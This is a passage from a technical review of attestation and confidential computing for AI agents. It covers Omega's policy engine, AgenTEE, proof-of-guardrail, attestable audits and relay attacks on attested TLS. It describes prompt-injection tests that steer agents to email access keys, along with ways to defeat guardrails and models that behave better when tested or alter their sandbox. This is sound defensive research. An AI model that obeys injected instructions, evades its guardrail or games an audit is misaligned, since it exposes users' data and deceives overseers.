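None of this decides whether an agent should take an action. Omega adds a policy engine in the orchestrator, where agents can't change or bypass it. The engine checks two kinds of message: tool calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools, and requests to other agents in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A rule for the coding agent might read:

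```
allow_packages :- endpointIs("packages.example")
                  ∧ functionIs("download")
                  ∧ le(numCalls("download"), 50)
```

This lets the agent use one function of the package server, at most fifty times. Other predicates can compare a function's arguments with a list or pattern, or require a person's approval.

The researchers tested the engine with attacks adapted from the benchmark MCPSecBench. Each attack planted an instruction for the agent to do something its user had not asked for, such as emailing a file of access keys to a stranger or buying two guitars instead of one. Without a policy, each type of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. With a policy written for each type, none succeeded, although stopping attacks that altered a payment amount depended on the user refusing to confirm the call.

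These results show that the engine enforces the rules it receives. They are weaker evidence of how well it would protect an operator who didn't know the attack in advance, because the researchers wrote a policy for each attack they planned to run. The researchers also left out attacks in which a malicious tool server impersonates a legitimate one, arguing that Omega's design already prevents them.

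Blocking an attack didn't always rescue the task. The researchers counted how often three models made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

When the engine refuses a call, it returns an error message. Some agents then return to the user's task, but many stay distracted. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, under 2.5% of the model's response time.

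### Omega's speed and its missing barriers

Bodea and colleagues measured Omega's overall speed on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, using a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared Omega with systems that give each agent its own container or virtual machine.

| Each agent's environment in the other system | Omega's startup | Omega's time per step | Omega's peak memory |
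|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 3.3 times slower | 36% longer | 1.54 GiB more |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 65 times faster | 7% longer | About a sixth |
| Confidential virtual machine | 181 times faster | 5% to 20% shorter | About a tenth |

An agent in Omega starts in about a tenth of a second. Messages between agents are three to seven times faster than in the other systems because they go through shared memory. The paper's introduction describes Omega as matching the performance of non-confidential systems, which is fair for virtual machines but overstates its performance relative to containers. Part of the difference comes from the GPU's confidential mode, which was off in both ordinary systems. The times per step exclude the time spent computing measurements.

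The more serious reservation is about security. The Omega prototype did not use the privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the measured startup. They estimated how much time the levels would add by multiplying the time for one switch between levels, about 0.01 milliseconds, by the number of switches a task would need. The result was at most 0.03% of the task's duration, so the barriers would probably not make Omega much slower. Nobody had attacked the barriers to see whether they would hold. An operator who deployed this prototype for the coding agent would have the policy engine and the outer confidential virtual machine, but not the hardware barrier that keeps a compromised agent away from the policy engine.

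### AgenTEE on a user's own device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) describes another research system, designed for phones and similar devices, where a company may want to run its private model on its customers' hardware. The system puts the program that runs the agent, the program that runs the model, and each outside company's application into separate confidential virtual machines.

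It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which adds confidential virtual machines to Arm processors. The device's ordinary hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but firmware checks what the hypervisor does to the confidential virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues put the firmware at about 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor at about 300,000, so removing the hypervisor from the trusted software leaves much less code to trust.

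Each virtual machine starts from a public image containing no secrets. It then sends its attestation evidence to the company whose component it will run, and the company sends back its model weights, prompts or code. The virtual machines also check one another's evidence before they communicate through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read.

No processor with CCA was on sale when the paper appeared, so the researchers used OpenCCA, a prototype of the architecture that runs on an inexpensive circuit board, the Radxa Rock 5B. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner on two small models and took the median time of nine queries for each combination. Queries took 4.1% to 5.1% longer with AgenTEE than with two ordinary processes sharing memory. The largest relative increase was from 93.45 to 98.25 seconds. Queries took at most 2.5% longer with AgenTEE than with two ordinary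 virtual machines.

Fixed overhead looks small next to such long queries. The prototype ran the model without a GPU or other accelerator, and with one, communication between the virtual machines might take a larger share of the time. The tests used one virtual machine for the agent and one for the model, without any outside applications, and timed only the exchanges between them. They therefore support the claim that separating an agent from its model can add little overhead, but they did not measure the overhead for an agent with ten applications, each in its own virtual machine.

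### Who has to trust whom

Omega and AgenTEE both hide an agent's memory from the host, but they do so for different people.

| | Omega | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the host | A cloud operator | The user |
| Whom the user distrusts | The cloud operator, and the suppliers of agents, models and tools until Omega has measured their components | The user trusts the device; protection from the suppliers is not a stated goal |
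| Whom the suppliers distrust | Other suppliers' agents, and the cloud operator | One another and the device's ordinary software |
| What everyone must trust | AMD, NVIDIA and Omega's own platform | Arm's design, the chip and its firmware |
| Who receives the evidence | The user | Each component's owner, and the other components |

The coding agent's customer, like Omega's user, has private data on somebody else's machine. In AgenTEE, the private assets are mainly the companies' weights, code and interfaces. AgenTEE sends the company, not the user, the evidence that a user would need to find out what the company's agent did with personal files.

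The two designs also concentrate trust differently. Omega's agents share a platform that can read all their messages, so it can enforce one policy and keep one log. AgenTEE has no such platform, so a flaw in one component's operating system doesn't immediately expose the others, but nobody can judge the whole sequence of actions.

### The survey's finding

Forough and colleagues concluded in their 2026 survey that several of the hardware parts appear mature enough for targeted uses, but that no broadly established framework yet combines them end to end for agents. They rated seven systems on nine security goals and gave full marks only when a paper described a mechanism aimed directly at the goal.

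Omega had the widest coverage, with five goals covered directly and four partly. It partly covered memory confidentiality, a record of where each result came from, freshness, and resistance to side channels (leaks through timing and other physical effects). No system directly covered freshness or side-channel resistance. The ratings apply to designs, so Omega gets credit for barriers its prototype lacked. The survey's three authors also worked on AgenTEE, which they did not rate.

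Combining the systems wouldn't automatically fill the gaps. AttestMCP lets an agent check evidence about a tool server before using it, and it covers the origin of messages better than Omega does, but it doesn't protect an agent's memory. CAEC, the method behind AgenTEE's shared memory, does protect memory, but only on Arm's architecture. Each system defines messages and verified partners differently, so somebody would have to design a way for one system to interpret another's evidence.

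Nitro Sandboxes, which the survey doesn't rate, combine a microVM, attestation and key release in one commercial product. They are enough for a single agent if the customer trusts AWS and accepts that the attestation evidence doesn't cover the model, egress rules or tools.

### One task, two agents and a tool

Suppose the coding agent traces its customer's bug to an outdated library. It asks a second agent, run by another company, to find a safe replacement, and the second agent looks up known flaws on an outside website. Both agents run in attested confidential virtual machines, and the customer has agreed to both connections as long as no source code goes to the website.

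| Step | What the evidence can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sends the repository to the coding agent | The approved software received it | What the agent will decide to do |
| The coding agent contacts the second agent | The second agent runs software that the first accepts | Whether the customer would accept it too |
| The coding agent describes the task | Which machine sent the message, and that nobody altered it | Whether the message includes the customer's condition |
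| The second agent queries the website | The website's certificate shows its address | What software it runs, what it keeps and whether its answer is true |
| The answer comes back through both agents | Each machine can sign what it received and sent | Whether the actions along the way were within the customer's permission |

The first difficulty is that the customer never sees the second agent's evidence, which the coding agent checks at the second step. The customer could still rely on that check if the checking software was among the measured programs and used reference values the customer had approved. Otherwise, the coding agent would have to forward the second agent's evidence, including a nonce chosen by the customer. Without that nonce, the evidence might date from an earlier job.

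The third step is harder to fix. The customer's condition is a sentence in the coding agent's instructions, and the agent's model writes a new message for the second agent. Suppose the model attaches a file from the billing system as background but leaves out the condition. The second agent then copies twenty lines of that file into its query to make the query more complete. This puts the customer's code on a third party's server, even though all the signatures are valid and all the measurements match.

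Forough and colleagues identify this as a general problem with delegation. In a conventional service, each request carries a signed token that lists what the recipient may do. Agents often pass permissions along as ordinary text, which any agent in the chain can misread or change. Evidence from every machine can show what code ran at each step, but no standard mechanism proves that the last action was within the permission given by the person who started the chain.

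If both agents ran in one Omega instance, a policy could require every query to the website to match the pattern of a package name and version number. The orchestrator would then block a query containing twenty lines of source code, even though the second agent had never received the condition. This works because the condition concerns the form of a message, whereas a condition such as "share only what is necessary" has no pattern to match. If two operators ran the agents on separate platforms, each platform would enforce only its own policy, so the customer would have to get its rule into both policies.

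Omega's design includes attestation for tools, and AttestMCP adds it to MCP, but an ordinary website provides no attestation evidence. Even an attested tool server running the approved software could return a false answer or one containing an injected instruction.

### Standards for agent identity and evidence

Agents from two companies need common formats to check each other without a special arrangement. The IETF's RFC 9334 defines a vocabulary for attestation, and the IETF's work on identity has progressed furthest for individual programs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed the field in April 2026 and found one approach ready for production. It combines the work of the IETF's WIMSE group with SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs short-lived credentials. A local authority checks a program's properties before issuing its credential, so other services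 can recognise that particular running copy.

This would let the second agent confirm that a message came from the coding agent's current sandbox and not from another of the operator's thousand copies. But the researchers say such a credential authenticates "the container and not the content". It remains valid even if a prompt injection changes what the agent is trying to do, and SPIFFE has no rules about what a recognised program may do.

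AIMS, a draft submitted to the WIMSE group, deals specifically with agents. It proposes to combine existing standards, and includes ways to manage an agent from creation to retirement and credentials with two identities. In April it was still an individual proposal with unfinished security sections, so a developer could not yet build a complete system from it.

Standards for agent permissions are less developed than standards for agent identity. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one application act for a user in another, works for a single step of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains, in which each agent should be able to pass on some of its permissions but never add to them. MCP leaves identity to other standards, and A2A lets agents sign information but leaves permission decisions outside the protocol.

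These gaps don't yet matter for many organisations because they don't identify their agents individually. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If the coding agent and forty others used the same key, the customer's Git server could not identify which of them had read the repository, however good the evidence about each one's sandbox.

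## Can attestation prove that a safeguard or a safety test was applied?

The coding agent's operator might also promise that a safety filter checks everything the agent sends back, and that the model behind the agent passed an independent safety test. The customer sees only the finished fix, so they can't confirm either promise. But the filter and the test are both computations, and attestation can cover computations as well as machines. A measured program runs the filter or the test, then puts hashes of the inputs and outputs into the signed evidence.

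### A guardrail inside the measured program

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or responses and blocks those that break its rules. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that developers advertise a guardrail but skip or misconfigure it. Developers usually want to keep their agent's prompts and other workings private, so users can't check for this by reading the code. The paper's method therefore makes the guardrail public and keeps the agent private.

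1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail into a wrapper, a public program that controls everything the agent receives and sends.
2. The developer starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent. This is late-loaded content, so the measurement doesn't cover it.
4. A user sends a message, and the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail to get a response.
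5. The wrapper hashes the message and the response together and requests evidence that includes this hash.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the public code, and repeats the hash.

If all three checks pass, the user can conclude, without knowing anything about the agent, that the response went through the guardrail. A genuine TEE signed the evidence, so the measurement is accurate. The measurement matches the public code, so that code was running, and it requests evidence only for responses that have been through the guardrail. A developer who removed the guardrail would change the measurement, and editing the response afterwards would change its hash.

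Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and sends messages on its owner's behalf, in a Nitro Enclave. They configured OpenClaw to reach its language model only through a small server inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it. The language model (GPT-5.1) and one of the guardrail models (Llama Guard 3, which labels text as safe or unsafe) both ran on outside companies' machines. The evidence therefore covers the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on the result, but not Llama Guard itself. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust those outside services.

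In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token and requested proof with the answer. The agent advised against it and added a summary containing the line "tee_verified: true". An agent outside any enclave could write the same line, so the user has to check the full signed document, which the enclave's server attaches without involving the model. In this version, the document's hash covers only the response, not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

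### What the guardrail tests measured

The researchers simulated tampering by changing the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the evidence 100 times, and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the software performs its checks properly. The researchers did not simulate attempts to fool the guardrail or take over the wrapper.

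| Operation | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response to a message from ToxicChat | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki, which searches the web | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the evidence took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave's machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of $8. The enclave costs more mainly because a Nitro Enclave keeps its whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. The difference would be smaller for an operator that already rents large machines.

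The guardrails made many more mistakes than the cryptography. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test data, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe items would get through with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Loki caught 81% of false statements but rejected 39% of true ones.

Publishing the guardrail also lets a malicious developer test harmful wordings against it in private until one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users while still presenting valid proofs. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, and advise users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and recommend. The method is therefore better at catching a developer who forgot or quietly dropped the guardrail than one who set out to defeat it.

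### Keeping the agent from taking over the wrapper

The argument from the measurement fails if the agent can change the wrapper after launch. The agent runs in the same enclave, and the TEE hasn't measured it. If the coding agent's operator used this system and let the agent run commands inside the enclave, one command might have the enclave sign evidence for text that the guardrail never checked, and another might alter the guardrail in memory. The evidence would still match, because it describes the wrapper as it was at launch. This could happen even if the operator is honest, since a prompt injection could lead the agent to run the same commands.

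Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts and other material that can't run as code, and removing every vulnerability from the wrapper. The first measure suits a chatbot but not a coding agent, which has to run tests. The agent's operator could run its commands in a separate virtual machine and let the wrapper pass messages back and forth. Omega's privilege levels were meant to provide a similar barrier within one machine, but its prototype did not use them.

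### Binding a test score to a model

Many developers find a public guardrail acceptable, but a safety benchmark often has to stay secret, because a developer who has the questions can train a model to answer them. Developers also rarely want to give their model's weights to an outside tester. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that takes the benchmark and the weights as secret inputs and publishes only their hashes and the score.

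1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes evidence that contains its public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check this evidence. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave runs the test and reduces the results to a single overall score.
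5. It publishes the score in a public log, with evidence linking it to the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.

The regulator has seen the test, so it can calculate the test's hash and confirm that the score comes from the version it approved. Everyone else can tell when two scores belong to the same model or the same test, without seeing the model or the test. They still have to trust the regulator's judgement that the test is good.

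The auditor's code handles the developer's weights and might try to copy them or interfere with the measurements. The enclave therefore runs the code and the model in an inner sandbox, and the code can leak little through a single score. The paper describes evidence that binds the score to both hashes, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would let someone attach a different score to genuine evidence.

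So far, the developer could still submit one model for testing and serve a different one. In the last part of the protocol, a new enclave fetches the audit's evidence from the log, loads the developer's model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a response with evidence that links the prompt, the response, the model and its score.

The developer can also have an enclave quantize the model before the test, which means compressing it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions. This proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' comparison, a version with 4 bits per weight answered 56.2% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly and an 8-bit version 57.5%, counting only answers in a readable format.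 The difference is small, but other abilities might suffer more.

### The cost of the audit prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B in a Nitro Enclave, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (messages that may draw out toxic replies). They report speed and cost in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

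| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 cores without an enclave | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU, since an ordinary processor outside an enclave already cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU (the paper's headline figure). The enclave itself slowed the processor by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

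Newer hardware has removed much of this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that confidential computing on a GPU adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model of the same size, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes, so a protected model can now be spread over several of them. Schnabl and colleagues had expected model size to remain limited because confidential GPUs could not work together.

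The prototype also requires everyone to trust AWS. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' TEEs, so each reader can rely on one they trust. Repeating the audit makes a false score harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights and the questions.

### A private benchmark on a private model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the engineering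 consortium MLCommons. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the coordinating software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. A 2024 trial had used only public material, namely the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

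The pilot had to deal with secret code as well as secret data. Google had to supply the program that runs Gemini, and that program could have been written to copy the questions out of the enclave. In the researchers' scheme, each side shows the other most of its code and blacks out the rest. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. This lets each side accept the other's code without reading the hidden parts.

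The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini's program depended on Google's private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so the testers could not inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system image, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

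Trask and colleagues base the protection on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chipmaker won't collude against a user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions, so the testers relied partly on Google to keep them secret. The researchers published no score, but the pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test with assets they both want to protect. The researchers found legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

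They also speculate that the method could help with tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. They write that if a model altered its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the test would halt. A launch measurement can't detect such a change, so the test system would have to keep measuring the sandbox during the run, using software the model couldn't access.

### Attesting other properties of a model

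Companies already publish model cards, short documents about a model's training, accuracy and limits, but readers have to trust them. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to back each entry with evidence. A measured script in an enclave calculates one property and signs the result together with hashes of the model and data it used. The property might be the ratio of women to men in the training data, the model's accuracy or fairness on a test set, or that a certain output came from a certain input.

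A verifier can link these statements by matching the hashes in them. Suppose one enclave certifies that model `4be1` answered 81% of test set `c310` correctly, and another certifies that model `4be1` produced a particular output. The verifier then knows how the model behind that output performed on the test. A trusted organisation has to certify separately that `c310` is a suitable test, because that is a matter of judgement. The verifier also accepts each kind of claim only from a script approved to make it, so a script that measures accuracy can't certify fairness.

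Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on small classifiers with at most 14.7 million parameters. Proving a model's accuracy added no more than 0.35% to the time the accuracy test took. Proving a single output added proportionally more time. For the smallest model, a prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and the evidence for it took 29.7. They cut the evidence time to 0.88 milliseconds by having the hardware certify a signing key once and then using that key for each output.

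Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the approach to language models on an Intel TDX machine with an H100 GPU. Their main difficulty was that large datasets don't fit in protected memory and have to stay on a disk that the host controls. If the system hashed the dataset first and read it again later, the host could swap the contents in between. It therefore hashes each record at the moment it uses it. Training usually reads records in random order, and the register formula from measured boot would give a different result for each order, so the system multiplies the hashes:

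dataset hash = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × ... mod q

Here h is a hash function that outputs a number, and q is a very large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Each record's position is part of its hash, so the result changes if a host returns record 7 when the program requests record 3.

For an evaluation, the evidence combines the GPU's own evidence with hashes of the model, its tokenizer (which turns text into tokens), the test data and the score. Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without when the questions fitted in memory, and 8.78 with and 7.80 without when the system read them from disk. Answering one prompt took 43 seconds with a proof instead of 15, mostly because the system hashed all 15 GB of the model. Spread over a session of 50 prompts, the same work raised the total only from 227 to 256 seconds.

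Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that it was correct. Their example is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Attestation can show that the developer used this method, but if the code has a bug, the evidence will still be valid even though the privacy protection may be missing.

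### Grant applications

Bicakci's proposal for grant reviews applies these ideas to a public agency. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to the model. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency applied its declared rules to the whole application. Bicakci proposes that the agency publish hashes of the approved model, rules and prompt in a public log when it adopts them. An appeal board could then compare the signed record of any evaluation with the log entry, so the agency could not change its rules unnoticed after seeing the applications.

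The weakest step is the removal of hidden text from each application, because the program that does it runs outside the TEE. A faulty or dishonest version could delete a paragraph that deserved a high score. The record would still contain correct hashes of the original and shortened files, so an auditor would have to clean the original again and compare the results to catch the deletion. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency alone maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

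Even if the cleaning is done honestly and the records are independent, scoring rules that favour a certain style of proposal would produce biased scores, each with a valid record. Bicakci therefore leaves the funding decision to a human panel. The design has no prototype, and its costs are unknown.

### A checked response or a tested model

Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits support different conclusions about the coding agent.

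| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence shows | A particular check ran on this response | This model once obtained this score on this test |
| When the check takes place | Each time the agent responds | Once, before use |
| What the developer can keep secret | The agent's prompts and design | The model's weights |
| What everyone can read | The guardrail and the wrapper | The enclave's image, the hashes and the score |
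| What the customer still has to judge | How often the guardrail is wrong | How closely the test resembles the job |

Suppose the operator uses a guardrail that searches every proposed fix for access keys, and an audit found that the model leaked a key in 2 of 500 test jobs. The customer can use the guardrail's proof to verify that the search covered today's fix, but not to learn how often the agent tries to leak keys or whether it has already sent one elsewhere through a tool the wrapper doesn't control. The audit gives a leak rate of 0.4%, but the customer can't use it to determine whether today's fix leaks a key.

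The audit's rate may also be wrong for this agent. The auditor tested a model with the audit's prompts, but the operator has added its own system prompt, tools and memory, which the audit's hashes don't cover. The operator could reduce this problem by submitting the complete agent for testing, but would then need a new audit after each significant change. Even then, a model that recognises tests may have behaved better during the audit than it does in deployment.

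Readers also need to know how many attempts were made before they can interpret an attested score. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. The laboratory could have attached genuine attestation evidence to that score. Results also vary between runs of a single model, and a model with a 5% chance of reaching the pass mark in one run has a 64% chance of reaching it at least once in 20. In Attestable Audits, the auditor has to encrypt the questions separately for each enclave, so it knows how many runs took place and can report the number. A developer that holds the test data itself can repeat the test in private, so its customers would need a log of every run, including the failures.

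## How does a verifier know which machine the evidence came from?

Proof that a guardrail ran, or that a model passed a test, helps the coding agent's customer only if it came from the machine doing the customer's job. A valid signature doesn't establish that, because a dishonest operator could send the repository to a poorly configured sandbox and fetch the evidence from a well-configured one. The evidence would have the right measurements and a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, but it would describe the wrong machine.

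*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads each request on a substitute machine, forwards it to the genuine service, and returns the genuine answer, so the customer might see nothing odd in the results.

### Relays and diversions

In a relay attack, the attacker stands between the customer and a genuine sandbox:

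```
Customer              Attacker            Genuine sandbox
   |                     |                       |
   |---- nonce --------->|                       |
   |                     |------ nonce --------->|
   |                     |<----- evidence -------|
   |<--- evidence -------|                       |
   |---- repository ---->|                       |
```

The genuine sandbox signs the customer's own nonce, so the evidence is fresh. The customer then sends its source code to whoever delivered that evidence.

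In a diversion, the attacker steers the connection to a different machine from the one the customer wanted. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, give an example with two machines. Someone has extracted machine B's attestation key, which signs its evidence, and the cloud provider's network sends machine A's traffic to B:

```
Customer                Machine A          Machine B
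(wants A)               (intact)           (attestation key stolen)
   |                       |                    |
   |---- nonce, redirected to B --------------->|
   |<--- A's measurements, signed with B's key -|
   |---- repository --------------------------->|
```

With B's key, the attacker can sign any measurements, including the ones the customer expects from A. The customer's software accepts the key because the manufacturer certified it just as it certified A's. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker receives the nonce before signing the evidence.

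In a relay, the evidence comes from an intact machine, but the connection ends somewhere else. Stopping this requires tying the evidence to the connection. In a diversion, the connection ends at the machine that produced the evidence, but the customer wanted a different one, so the verifier has to identify the machine.

### Replacing a server's name with its measurements

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on a secret without sending it. For example, with unrealistically small numbers, the customer might pick 6 and send the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The sandbox picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5^15, which is 19. The customer then raises 19 to the power 6, the sandbox raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is the secret. With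 numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees both messages can't calculate the secret.

An attacker in the middle can run a separate exchange with each side. If the attacker picks 13, it sends 21 to both and ends up sharing the secret 18 with the customer and the secret 7 with the sandbox.

Ordinary TLS prevents this with a certificate. The server signs the handshake messages with a long-term key, and a certificate authority has confirmed that the key belongs to a name, such as `agent.example`. Attested TLS combines the handshake with attestation, and many versions send the evidence in place of that certificate. The server then signs the handshake with a temporary key, and the evidence contains a hash of the matching public key.

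The client then learns what software it has reached, but not which machine is running it. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found that none of these protocols verifies the server's identity (*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, 2026). An attacker can redirect a connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, so a single compromised TEE could endanger all such connections.

### A formal search for attacks

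The researchers used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, as Tamarin does in the Omega analysis. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) describes the model. In it, the server is the attester, and the client checks the evidence itself. The attacker controls the network and may also learn the machine's long-term identity key, a virtual machine's temporary connection key, or the chip's attestation key.

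The model assumes that the machine measures its software correctly and that the client has the right reference values and public keys. It leaves out attacks that change something after it is checked but before it is used. Sardar compared a version of Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares the evidence before the handshake, with a draft submitted to the IETF that produces it during the handshake.

| Security goal | RA-TLS | IETF draft |
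|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the evidence | Met | Met |
| The evidence is fresh | Not met | Met |
| The client can authenticate the server | Not met | Not met |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Not met | Not met |

The draft's main improvement was a nonce, which fixed only freshness. Sardar then tried five repairs, all of which let the client authenticate the server. In the repairs that the slides show in detail, the server proves its identity by also signing with a long-term key belonging to the physical machine. Only one repair tied the evidence to the secret from the key exchange, and none tied it to the key that encrypts the customer's data.

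### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

In later work, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for relay attacks on attestation during the handshake. They started from a version that already resisted diversions, so any attack they found would be a separate problem. They expressed the property they wanted as a rule about a piece of evidence *E*:

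if the client accepts *E* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server produced *E* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*

The small-number example breaks this rule when the attacker relays the evidence, because the customer's secret is 18 and the sandbox's is 7.

A TLS connection has several secrets, and the researchers tested the rule for three of them. The weakest version of the rule concerns the secret from the key exchange. A stronger version concerns the handshake key, which also depends on the full text of the first two messages. The strongest concerns the application key, which depends on every message up to the one that completes the server's part of the handshake. The strongest version is the one that matters because the application key encrypts the customer's repository in transit.

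They then tested seven values that a server could put in the evidence's data field. Both sides calculate one of these, the early exporter, from the client's first message. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft that the IETF hosts but has not adopted, lists the values and their known users.

| Value in the data field | Known users |
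|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI, before it revised its specification |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, an industry prototype, Meta's revised specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Version 6 of the IETF draft |

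Analysis with ProVerif showed that all seven were insecure. None could satisfy the strongest version of the rule, because the server sends its evidence before it has finished its part of the handshake. The application key doesn't exist yet at that point, so the evidence can't include anything derived from it.

If the data field contains only a nonce, an attacker just has to forward messages. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. With that key, the attacker conducts its own key exchange with the customer, obtains evidence from the genuine sandbox, and signs the handshake as the sandbox. The coding agent's customer would be exposed to the same attack in the exchange described earlier, where the sandbox hashes the nonce together with its public key.

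A private key could leak if the operator supplies it while the sandbox is running and keeps a copy, or if the software has a bug. Bad random numbers can also make a key predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite some AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and warn that a copied virtual machine may generate the same keys as the original. A coding agent adds another risk because it runs unreviewed commands in the sandbox. If those commands can read the connection key, a prompt injection could make the agent send it to the attacker.

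### CVE-2026-33697 and the separate advisories

CVE-2026-33697 is a publicly known security flaw in one product, Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key, through physical access to the server or leaks from the processor. A complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the flaw, and no patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

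Other advisories describe different flaws or different products. Sardar and colleagues list these, with severity scores out of 10:

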